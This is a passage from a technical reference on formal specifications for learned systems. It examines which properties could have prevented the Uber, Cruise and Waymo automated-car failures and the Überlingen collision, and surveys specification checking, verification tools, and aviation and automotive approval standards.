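A learned model of human judgment is, in effect, a specification network that defines "harmful" instead of "stop sign". It has the same weakness, because a proof shows only that the system avoids what the model classifies as harmful. The danger is greater, since a capable system that searches for outputs the model accepts may find harmful ones that it accepts by mistake. Explicit statements of what counts as harmful avoid that problem, but someone has to write them.

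Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm formally. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to models of the world, not the world itself, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model accurately enough. For example, an answer to a chemistry question may help a student or a poisoner. Whether the answer causes harm depends on who reads it and what that person does next, so no condition on the text alone can determine whether it will.

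Supporters can reply by narrowing the task. If an AI system may only adjust the settings of a power grid, its specification can consist of limits on voltages and line temperatures, and most of the world model comes from physics. This is a strong reply for such systems, but it gives up generality, so it offers little for an assistant that talks to millions of people about any subject.

The best-known programme to pursue the idea is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Its public results by 2026 were mainly mathematical foundations, software for building and checking models, and work on bounded applications. There is still no known proof that a general-purpose AI system avoids harm as defined in a formal specification, and no such specification is widely accepted.

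## Which real failures would each kind of specification have caught?

Engineers can use accident reports to compare these sources outside the laboratory. For each failure, they can write down a property that did not hold at the critical moment, then ask which source could have supplied it beforehand and whether a verifier could have checked it.

For each of the ten incidents below, an official investigation or a safety recall documented what the software did. All of them involve automated cars in the United States, where companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Eight involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A recall of such cars is often a software update.

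### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also lists what the software made of the pedestrian in her last seconds:

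| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the lane to the left |
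| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system kept changing how it classified the woman and never settled on "pedestrian". These were perception errors, but the harm they did depended on rules that the software followed as designed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as driving along the lane. When the class changed, the system ignored the past positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system kept ignoring the past positions that showed this.

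A correct label might not have been enough either. The system assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from their observed motion, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to step in, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and its design didn't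 allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The published limits and speeds allow a rough estimate of when the car could still have stopped. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 7 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop. The Volvo was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. At that moment, the system classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

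The one-second delay probably mattered less than the bad predictions. Even if the system had braked as hard as its limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph when it hit, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have fallen to the low 20s.

### Who could have written the missing rules?

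The rule about past positions is easy to turn into a property. Let v(h, c) be the velocity that the tracker estimates from the measured positions h and the sequence of labels c:

for all h, c and c′, |v(h, c) − v(h, c′)| ≤ δ.

In other words, relabelling an object must not noticeably change its estimated speed or direction. The tolerance δ allows for the fact that a tracker may reasonably smooth the motion of a truck and a pedestrian differently. The property comes from physics, since a body moves the same way whatever it is called. It involves two runs, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express for a network. If Uber's rule was ordinary code, as seems likely, a simple test would have exposed the fault.

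A stopping-distance rule alone would not have caught this failure. Such a rule might require braking whenever an object's velocity would carry it into the car's lane within stopping distance. If the rule took that velocity from the tracker, the car would have satisfied it for most of the approach, because the tracker reported an object that was standing still or moving along its own lane.

Experts could have supplied the missing case of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and their training covered this situation. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. If someone had asked the operators to list hazards, they would probably have included this one.

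The same car also had an older system, Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, and the car avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, gave similar results. Uber's engineers could have used the Volvo system as a specification, as researchers used the ACAS Xu lookup table, and required their own software to brake no later than Volvo's would.

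A norm ball specification would have added little, because when a network mislabels the input at the centre of the ball, an ordinary test on that input reveals the failure without a verifier. The developers needed this scene, correctly labelled, in their test set.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, account for jaywalking, remove the braking delay and allow braking to soften a collision. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. That version also contained other changes, so the rerun doesn't show which change made the difference.

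### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic instead of remaining stopped.

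Accounts differ on how well the car tracked her. Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used Exponent's report to reconstruct a timeline in which the car lost track of her two seconds before it hit her and then recognised her only intermittently. Both accounts can be right if Exponent's finding refers to the time before the first collision. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car seems to have worked as designed.

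A car that may have hit a person must not move again until someone has checked, and this property failed at the critical moment. Koopman argues that remote staff should at least have had to approve any movement, but the car was already pulling over when they connected.

A verifier could have checked the logic that chooses a response to each type of collision, and might have approved it, because the error was in classifying the collision. A safer precondition would not depend on that classification. It could, for example, require the car to stay still after any collision if it had recognised a pedestrian within five metres during the last second. The car had done so about 0.3 seconds before impact. Uber's tracking problem was similar, since both systems discarded recent information about a person.

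An expert could have thought of the rule about staying still without foreseeing the whole chain of events, just by imagining that a car might hit someone and not know where that person is. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 to 100 million miles, so road tests would rarely reveal the fault.

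A second property, derived from physics, could require the car to brake as soon as anything enters its lane within stopping distance. In this crash, the pedestrian entered the lane 21.5 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car took about half a second to send its braking command.

Traffic law might have produced a third specification. Earlier, while the woman was crossing the robotaxi's own lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule on pedestrians in crosswalks, which requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary. An engineer would have to define "as necessary" in numbers before using the rule as a specification, as with the German rule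 on following distance.

### When the car had detected the hazard

In several Waymo recalls, the car detected the hazard but responded incorrectly. In the clearest example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then drove on too early. The software already had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted others' intentions. After that, the cars sometimes moved because the system determined that they were in the bus's way. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hit.

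The property comes almost word for word from traffic law, which requires a stopped car to stay stopped while the lights flash or the arm is out. Of the ten incidents, this is also the best case for mining. Earlier releases did not violate the property, so a program could have derived it from their logs and used it as a regression test for the August release.

Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If the property takes the assistant's answer as its precondition, the car satisfied it, because that version of the specification falsely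 assumes that the assistant is always right.

Flooding caused a similar failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and kept going. An expert could have required the car to stop before any water it judges possibly impassable, and physics gives the distance at which it must begin to brake. As an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, Waymo excluded more places and weather conditions from the operational design domain, so that the cars would be less likely to face the decision.

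In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge around it on the map, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car steer away. Whatever the score, the car's path would have violated the simple property that a planned path never passes through a permanent object.

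The remedy covered 672 vehicles and included adding hard edges around poles on the map to meet Waymo's own specifications. This suggests that a suitable rule already existed and that nobody had enforced it in that alley. A program could have checked every pole on the map against that rule without analysing a neural network.

### When the car misread the scene

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Two Waymo cars hit it within minutes of each other. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covering 444 vehicles, says the software may have predicted the pickup's motion wrongly. Physics limits such predictions. If an object is at x with velocity v and cannot accelerate at more than a, its predicted position p after t seconds must satisfy:

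|p − (x + vt)| ≤ at²/2.

Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 m/s and a is 8 m/s². After one second, it must be within 4 metres of a point 10 metres away in its direction of travel. If the software predicted that the pickup would drive in the direction it faced, the prediction would have been about 20 metres off. The recall doesn't describe the actual error, so this is only one possibility. A verifier could check the property on a prediction network, because the inputs are positions and speeds.

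Gates and chains are a harder case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and refers to 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. It attributes them to how the car detected the barrier or how it responded, without saying how many collisions had each cause. A rule that the planned path never crosses a closed barrier covers the bad responses. To cover a missed chain, someone would have to specify what chains look like to the sensors. A norm ball could make matters worse. A thin chain changes only a few pixels, so a norm that counts changed pixels could require the network to give the same answer with or without the chain.

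In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On 18 May, seven more drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper quotes the filing's two explanations, that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

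In November, Waymo again recalled its cars over closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November, then three more in the days after a software update meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California had just barred the company's cars from its freeways.

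By the autumn, Waymo clearly knew that its cars must not enter closed lanes, so another source of specifications would not have helped much. The difficulty was getting the cars to satisfy that property when its precondition depends on recognising cones and signs. Waymo also knew about the problem with gates and chains before NHTSA began its inquiry.

Waymo filed a separate recall the same day for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The rule is again obvious, but nobody has a formula for which arm movements by an officer mean "stop".

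### The incidents against the sources

The table below matches each failure with a property and a likely source. These matches are this reference's own analysis, made with hindsight. "Yes" in the last column means that an engineer could state the property over numbers or simple flags, not that current verifiers could handle the companies' networks.

| Incident | Property that was false | Likely source | Could a verifier check it? |
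|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018: tracking | Relabelling an object does not change its estimated motion | Physics | Yes |
| Uber, 2018: crossing | The system predicts that pedestrians may cross anywhere | Expert | Yes, if the object's class is correct |
| Uber, 2018: braking | The car brakes no later than the factory system would | Older system | Yes, for given sensor readings |
| Cruise, 2023: dragging | The car stays still if it may have hit a person | Expert | Yes, using recent tracking data |
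| Cruise, 2023: late braking | The car brakes when anything enters its lane within stopping distance | Physics | Yes, once the car has detected the object |
| Waymo, 2023: towed pickup | Predicted positions are physically reachable | Physics | Yes |
| Waymo, 2024: pole | No planned path crosses a permanent object | Expert | Yes, once the car has detected the object |
| Waymo, 2022–2024: gates and chains | No planned path crosses a closed barrier | Expert | Only for detected barriers |
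| Waymo, 2025: school buses | A stopped car stays stopped while the bus signals | Traffic law, or mining an earlier release | Yes, if the signal status is correct |
| Waymo, 2026: flood | The car stops before possibly impassable water | Expert and physics | Yes, once the car has detected the water |
| Waymo, spring 2026: construction zones | The car does not enter a closed zone | Expert | Only for recognised zones |
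| Waymo, autumn 2026: closed lanes | The car does not enter a closed lane | Expert, or the spring recall | Only for recognised closures |
| Waymo, 2026: police signals | The car stays stopped until the officer waves it on | Traffic law | No, gestures lack a formal definition |

Experts, including lawmakers, could have supplied a property for nine of the ten incidents, and physics could have helped with four. Norm balls are common in the verification competition but do not appear for any of the incidents.

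That absence partly results from how the incidents were chosen. A recall describes behaviour that people can put into words, which favours rules that experts could have written. If a tiny change in an image caused a misclassification, the investigators might record only that the car failed to recognise something. The published data can't rule out that such changes caused some of the class changes in Tempe.

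Hindsight also favours the experts because the table leaves out the rules they might have written that never mattered. A list long enough to include towed pickups, chains and flooded roads might run to thousands of entries, and the table doesn't show how many of those would have been too strict. For instance, a rule against crossing any detected object would leave a car stuck behind a plastic bag.

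### What larger counts can add

Ten incidents are too few to show how common each cause is. Larger collections exist, but most count outcomes, not causes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, covers 2,759 reports. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five involved a collision with one, and three involved an injury. The resume does not sort the conflicts by whether detection, prediction or planning went wrong.

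Uber's record before the Tempe crash has the same limitation. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Some of the rear-end crashes may have followed needless braking, which an over-strict specification can cause, but the NTSB's figures don't show how many.

In 2018, Banerjee and colleagues sorted 5,328 disengagements by cause, using reports that companies had filed in California. A disengagement is an event in which a human driver or the system itself ends automated driving. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems for perception, decision and control. This supports the view that learned components deserve attention, but it doesn't test the table's main pattern, because the figure combines failures to detect a hazard with bad decisions about a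 hazard the car had detected. Most disengagements also didn't involve a crash, and each company described them in its own way.

### Überlingen and the reversal rule

An older example of an accident that changed a specification comes from conventional software. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both planes carried TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace. TCAS II's logic consists of hand-written rules.

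An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, they received a TCAS advisory to climb, while the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended until they collided. TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter, but its rules for doing so could fail when two aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude.

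The missing property is that the system must reverse its advice if the aircraft keep converging despite it. This need was foreseeable because a near miss over Japan in January 2001 had also begun with conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS. A physics model could have shown that the property was needed, but only if it allowed for a pilot who disobeys. The 2015 proofs about ACAS X would not have covered this encounter because they assume a steady intruder, though Cleaveland and colleagues later relaxed that assumption.

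Version 7.1 of the TCAS II standard, published in 2008, added a check on whether each aircraft is following the system's advice. If one is not, the system can reverse its advice to the other. European rules required airliners already in service to carry the new version by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

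## How is a specification checked and approved before use?

Correcting a specification after an accident can take years, as it did after Überlingen, so it is better to find gaps before the product enters service. A program can find some defects in minutes, before anyone has trained a network. Finding others requires people with the right knowledge to read the specification, and safety standards describe who should do that.

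### Testing the specification

If no input can satisfy a property's precondition, the property holds for every network, however bad. Suppose an engineer restricts the braking property to speeds above 40, thinking in km/h, but the network's speed input runs from 0 to 35 m/s. The verifier reports a proof because there is nothing to check. To detect this, she can replace the postcondition with one that is always false and run the verifier again. It should return a counterexample, which in this case is any input that satisfies the precondition. If it reports a proof instead, no input satisfies the precondition.

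Beer and colleagues at IBM described this problem in hardware verification in 1997. In their experience, about 20% of properties held vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and every such case pointed to a real mistake in the design, the property or the model of the design's environment.

Two properties conflict if some input falls under both and no output can satisfy both. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, the stopping-distance formula requires a braking command of at least 0.5 within 159 metres of an obstacle. A second rule, meant to prevent needless braking, might limit the command to 0.2 when the obstacle is more than 100 metres away. At 30 m/s and 120 metres, no network can obey both. A solver can find this input from the two properties alone. An engineer who skips this check may spend weeks retraining networks that all break one of the rules.

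Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts. In a system that ranks advisories, one rule might rank "weak left" above "clear of conflict", a second "strong left" above "weak left", and a third "clear of conflict" above "strong left". Any two of these rules are compatible, but no ranking satisfies all three. Rules that cover different inputs can also conflict. One rule might require a braking command of at least 0.5 at 30 metres, and another a command of at most 0.2 at 20 metres. These are compatible unless a third rule forbids braking to increase with distance.

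Engineers can also test the specification against a system that people already trust, such as the ACAS Xu lookup table. Suppose an older braking program issues a brake command of 0.3 at 20 metres when the car is moving at 5 m/s. This breaks the rule that requires at least 0.5 within 20 metres, but it slows the car by 2.4 m/s² and stops it in about 5 metres, so the rule is too strict at low speed. In other cases the older system may be wrong, so someone has to examine each disagreement.

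Engineers can find out what a specification leaves out by building faulty networks on purpose and checking which ones it rejects, a method software engineers call mutation testing. The table shows this method applied to the original braking property, which required a command of at least 0.5 from 0 to 20 metres.

| Broken network | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | Never brakes | Rejected |
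| f(x) = min(1, x/50) | Brakes harder as the obstacle gets further away | Rejected |
| f(x) = 1 | Always brakes fully | Accepted |
| f(x) = 1 up to 21 metres, 0 beyond | Ignores obstacles until they are very close | Accepted |

As the first section noted, the network that always brakes passes the specification. The last network would stop a car travelling at 15 m/s in time, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. The specification therefore needs a rule that covers higher speeds and longer distances.

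Engineers can test a specification on many altered networks, made by changing the sign of a weight, deleting neurons or mislabelling part of the training data. Some of these changes are harmless, so a person has to check whether the networks that pass are actually faulty. The test also reveals only gaps related to faults that somebody thought to introduce.

A specification that wrongly assumes dry roads could pass all of these checks. The reference program might make the same assumption, and none of the calculations compare the assumed deceleration with actual deceleration on a real road.

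### Deciding what to do about a counterexample

When a verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer should first run it through the network she will deploy, which rounds its numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues report that some counterexamples from competition benchmarks are not counterexamples for the rounded network, and that rounding can also invalidate a proof. She should then ask whether the input could occur in practice, because a verifier may combine values that never appear together, as with the video-streaming network.

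Suppose the specification requires a braking command of at least 0.5 at distances up to 30 metres, and the network returns 0.4 at 30 metres. If this counterexample is real, she has three options.

- **Repair the network.** She can retrain it, or override it where it is known to be wrong, as safety nets do for ACAS Xu.
- **Correct the property.** A car at 10 m/s needs only about 6 metres to stop, so she could add speed to the precondition and require firm braking only when the car needs it.
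- **Accept the deviation.** If the car never exceeds 15 m/s, she can keep both the network and the property, because this network stops the car in time from any speed below 20 m/s.

She should record the counterexample, the decision, the evidence and who made the decision. Otherwise, the next engineer will see only a failed property and may repeat the work or ignore a real fault. She should also record what would reopen the question. Here, acceptance depends on the 15 m/s limit, so it lapses if a later model of the car goes faster. Katz and colleagues gave a similar reason when they set aside Property 2 of the ACAS Xu set.

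Correcting the property is often the option that takes the least work and is easiest to misuse. If engineers narrow the property every time the network violates it, they end up describing what the network already does, and proving that description gives little evidence of safety. One safeguard is to have someone who did not train the network approve each change. The engineers should also repeat the earlier checks, because a narrower precondition may exclude every input.

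Aviation formally accepts deviations through open problem reports, each of which describes a known fault that remains in a product when the authority approves it and explains why the fault is tolerable. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their draft guidelines for machine learning in aviation, extends this practice to learned components. The draft treats a deployed model as software that can qualify with some open problem reports remaining, but only if the model is correct.

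### The embedding gap

A property can pass every check and still fail to express the intended requirement, because the requirement is about aircraft or road users while the network receives only numbers. One piece of code, e, turns a real situation p into inputs for the network f, and another, u, interprets the outputs. The system computes u(f(e(p))), but the verifier usually examines only f. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the embedding gap.

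Property 1 of the ACAS Xu set covers intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away. Before the distance reaches the network, the surrounding software subtracts a mean of 19,791.091 feet and divides by a range of 60,261 feet. This converts the limit to exactly 0.6, which explains the odd figure in feet. The highest permitted score, 1,500, becomes about 3.991 in the same way.

If engineers retrain the network on data with a mean distance of 25,000 feet but reuse the old property file, the limit of 0.6 corresponds to 61,157 feet, which is beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. The check for an empty precondition still passes because many numbers satisfy the precondition, but a proof would cover no encounter that the system handles.

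The gap can also produce false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. Listing the two values separately slows the verifier down, so engineers usually let the input range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, a value that means neither yes nor no. A proof over the whole range remains valid because the range includes both 0 and 1.

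Vehicle, a specification language, lets users state a property in terms of real-world quantities and specify how these are converted to network inputs. Its compiler then translates the property into the form the verifier needs. Vehicle can pass the proved property to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, where the user proves that the rest of the system is safe. For the braking car, the verifier would prove how hard the network brakes at each distance and speed, and the user would prove in Agda that this braking stops the car in time. Vehicle also checks that lists of inputs have the right length before verification begins. Its main drawback is that it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

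CAISAR moves the conversion into the network. For ACAS Xu, it creates a new network file that scales the distances, angles and speeds, runs the original network, and converts the scores back. The user can then write 55,947.691 feet and a score of 1,500 in the specification, so an expert on collision avoidance can read both.

The added steps make verification harder. *The CAISAR Platform* compares the two forms of the ten ACAS Xu properties, using one network for each property. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties in the scaled form but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers in both forms except for three crashes. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to Properties 4, 5 and 9 in the original units, although none should exist. An engineer who had used only that tool might have tried to repair a network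 that had no fault. CAISAR's developers reported the problem to Marabou's developers.

Neither language can check whether the user has entered the right conversion. If the specification uses a different mean from the flight software, the proof does not apply to the system that actually flies. For a pedestrian detector, nobody can write the conversion down, because it begins with light entering a camera.

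### How aviation divides the work

Two documents cover the path from an aircraft's requirements to its software. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, gives guidelines for developing aircraft systems. DO-178C, from the American standards organisation RTCA, covers software. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards organisation, publishes equivalents of both.

The work starts with a safety assessment, which identifies how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. That severity determines the development assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. Engineers then write the system requirements. Under ARP4754B, they must show that these requirements are correct and complete, using methods such as analysis, simulation, tests and expert review. At levels A and B, someone other than the author must take part in this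 validation.

The software team takes over only after this. Under DO-178C, it refines the requirements and shows that the code meets them. If a system requirement is wrong, software that implements it perfectly can still pass. The software team should report a mistake it notices, but the system team is responsible for finding it. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) explains parts of the system guidance that needed further explanation. Its recommendations have no regulatory force.

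Designers also add requirements that don't exist at the system level, called derived requirements. For example, the designers of the early ACAS Xu networks trained separate networks for nine values of τ, including 5 and 10 seconds. At τ = 7, the software has to use one of those two networks, and the requirement to keep aircraft apart doesn't determine which. The wrong choice could make a threat seem less urgent than it is. Both standards therefore require engineers to send derived requirements back to the people who do the safety assessment.

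EASA, the European regulator, applies the same division of work to learned components in its Concept Paper Issue 2. The company seeking approval should write requirements for the component's function, safety, security and data, and define the conditions in which it will operate. It should then validate each requirement by the usual methods for aircraft systems. Experts in both the learned component and the surrounding system should check that the list of operating conditions is correct and complete. The company also has to document that every derived requirement has reached the safety assessment, including any that arise during training.

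EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, acknowledges that the usual method of deriving requirements level by level may not be enough to describe a learned system's behaviour fully. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. EASA's guidance partly compensates with requirements on the data, such as their source, their labelling and how well they represent the operating conditions. These requirements help to control what the network learns, but they do not give a verifier a statement to prove.

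In the 2026 paper, EASA also proposes that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company that relies on the output without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The language models described earlier, which turn sentences into properties, could therefore avoid qualification, but only if an expert reviews every property they write. Approving a sample, or only the box around a bird's beak, would not meet that condition.

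### Rules for learned components in late 2026

No aviation rule written specifically for learned components is final. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

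In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 3 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

The industry guidelines are late as well. SAE and EUROCAE originally called their joint document an aerospace standard (AS6983), but it is now a recommended practice (ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe). In August 2025, they were working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

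Its first issue will cover only supervised learning, in networks that stay fixed once in service, and only up to level C. If the safety assessment, which comes first, assigns a higher level, engineers cannot use the document. This limit may exclude ACAS X, the field's standard test case. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic consequences. If the safety assessment confirmed this, a network issuing those advisories would be assigned a level well above C.

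In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it intends to work through existing approval processes and industry standards, begin with lower-risk uses, and treat systems that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn in service. The roadmap contains principles rather than detailed requirements. For new technology, the FAA and a company can agree on what evidence a particular project needs and record it in an issue paper.

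British military rules give the authority a more direct role. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, requires developers to define performance targets for AI components in their operating context and to demonstrate, with confidence that matches the risk, that the components meet them. For certified aircraft systems, the company should raise a review item for the authority to agree. If an AI component replaces an existing method, including human decisions, the developers must also consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable.

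### Who approved the ACAS Xu standard?

The lookup tables needed more formal approval than the ten properties did. RTCA's Special Committee 147 and EUROCAE's Working Group 75, which include manufacturers, regulators and researchers, wrote the ACAS Xu standard together. RTCA's Program Management Committee and EUROCAE's Council approved it, and the two organisations published it in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275. The standard has legal effect only where a regulator adopts it or accepts it as evidence.

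This history supports using the table as the specification for a network, because a recognised group has already agreed on the table's advice. That agreement doesn't cover a network that only approximates the table, so a company would have to show that the differences are harmless or remove them, for example with a safety net. The ten properties came from a research paper, so a company that wanted to rely on them would have to validate them itself. The unclear results for Properties 1 and 2 suggest that this would take some work.

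### When a car causes harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard, set a safety goal for it and derive hardware and software requirements. They must review these requirements and then check in the vehicle that the safety goals are appropriate and met. For the highest risk class, the final safety assessor must be independent of the development team's management.

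A system that works as designed can still cause harm if the design is wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software delayed braking for one second, as its designers had specified. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm that can result from an inadequate specification, even if no part has failed, or from inadequate performance, such as a camera network that misses pedestrians in fog.

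Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness becomes dangerous. In Tempe, one such condition was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Developers can then change the function or restrict where the car operates. They test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones through simulation and road driving. Finally, they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and recommend releasing the product, releasing it with conditions or rejecting it.

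ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, define requirements for its data, and revise both as training and tests reveal new weaknesses. They then argue, with evidence, that the AI system is safe enough for its intended use. SMIRK's developers built a similar argument under AMLAS.

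### Does anyone have to sign the specification?

The table gives the answer for each document. "Evidence" means what a developer would have to produce to justify the specification.

| Document | Who must approve the specification of a learned component? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B and DO-178C | No named individual; independent validation at levels A and B, and the authority approves the product | Safety assessment, validation records, links from requirements to tests |
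| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Experts must review the operating conditions; the company chooses them | Validation of every requirement, including derived ones |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | No separate approver described; requirements come from the system level | Varies with the effect of a failure on safety |
| FAA roadmap | No separate approver | Agreed for each project |
| MAA notice | The MAA agrees to a review item for certified aircraft systems | Performance targets and proof that the component meets them |
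| ISO 26262 | Independent reviewers check key safety documents, and a named person signs the product's release | Safety case, reviews and vehicle tests |
| ISO 21448 | No outside body; the developer decides on release | Analysis of triggering conditions, and tests of known and unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No outside body | Safety argument, data records and test results |

In most of these cases, approval applies to a product or a set of documents rather than to each property. An official could approve an aircraft without seeing the line in a property file that contains the number 0.6. Authorities can ask for such details, but they need to know the file matters and have someone who can read it. EASA's paper for other authorities recommends that they decide early which evidence they can review themselves and which may need independent assessment.

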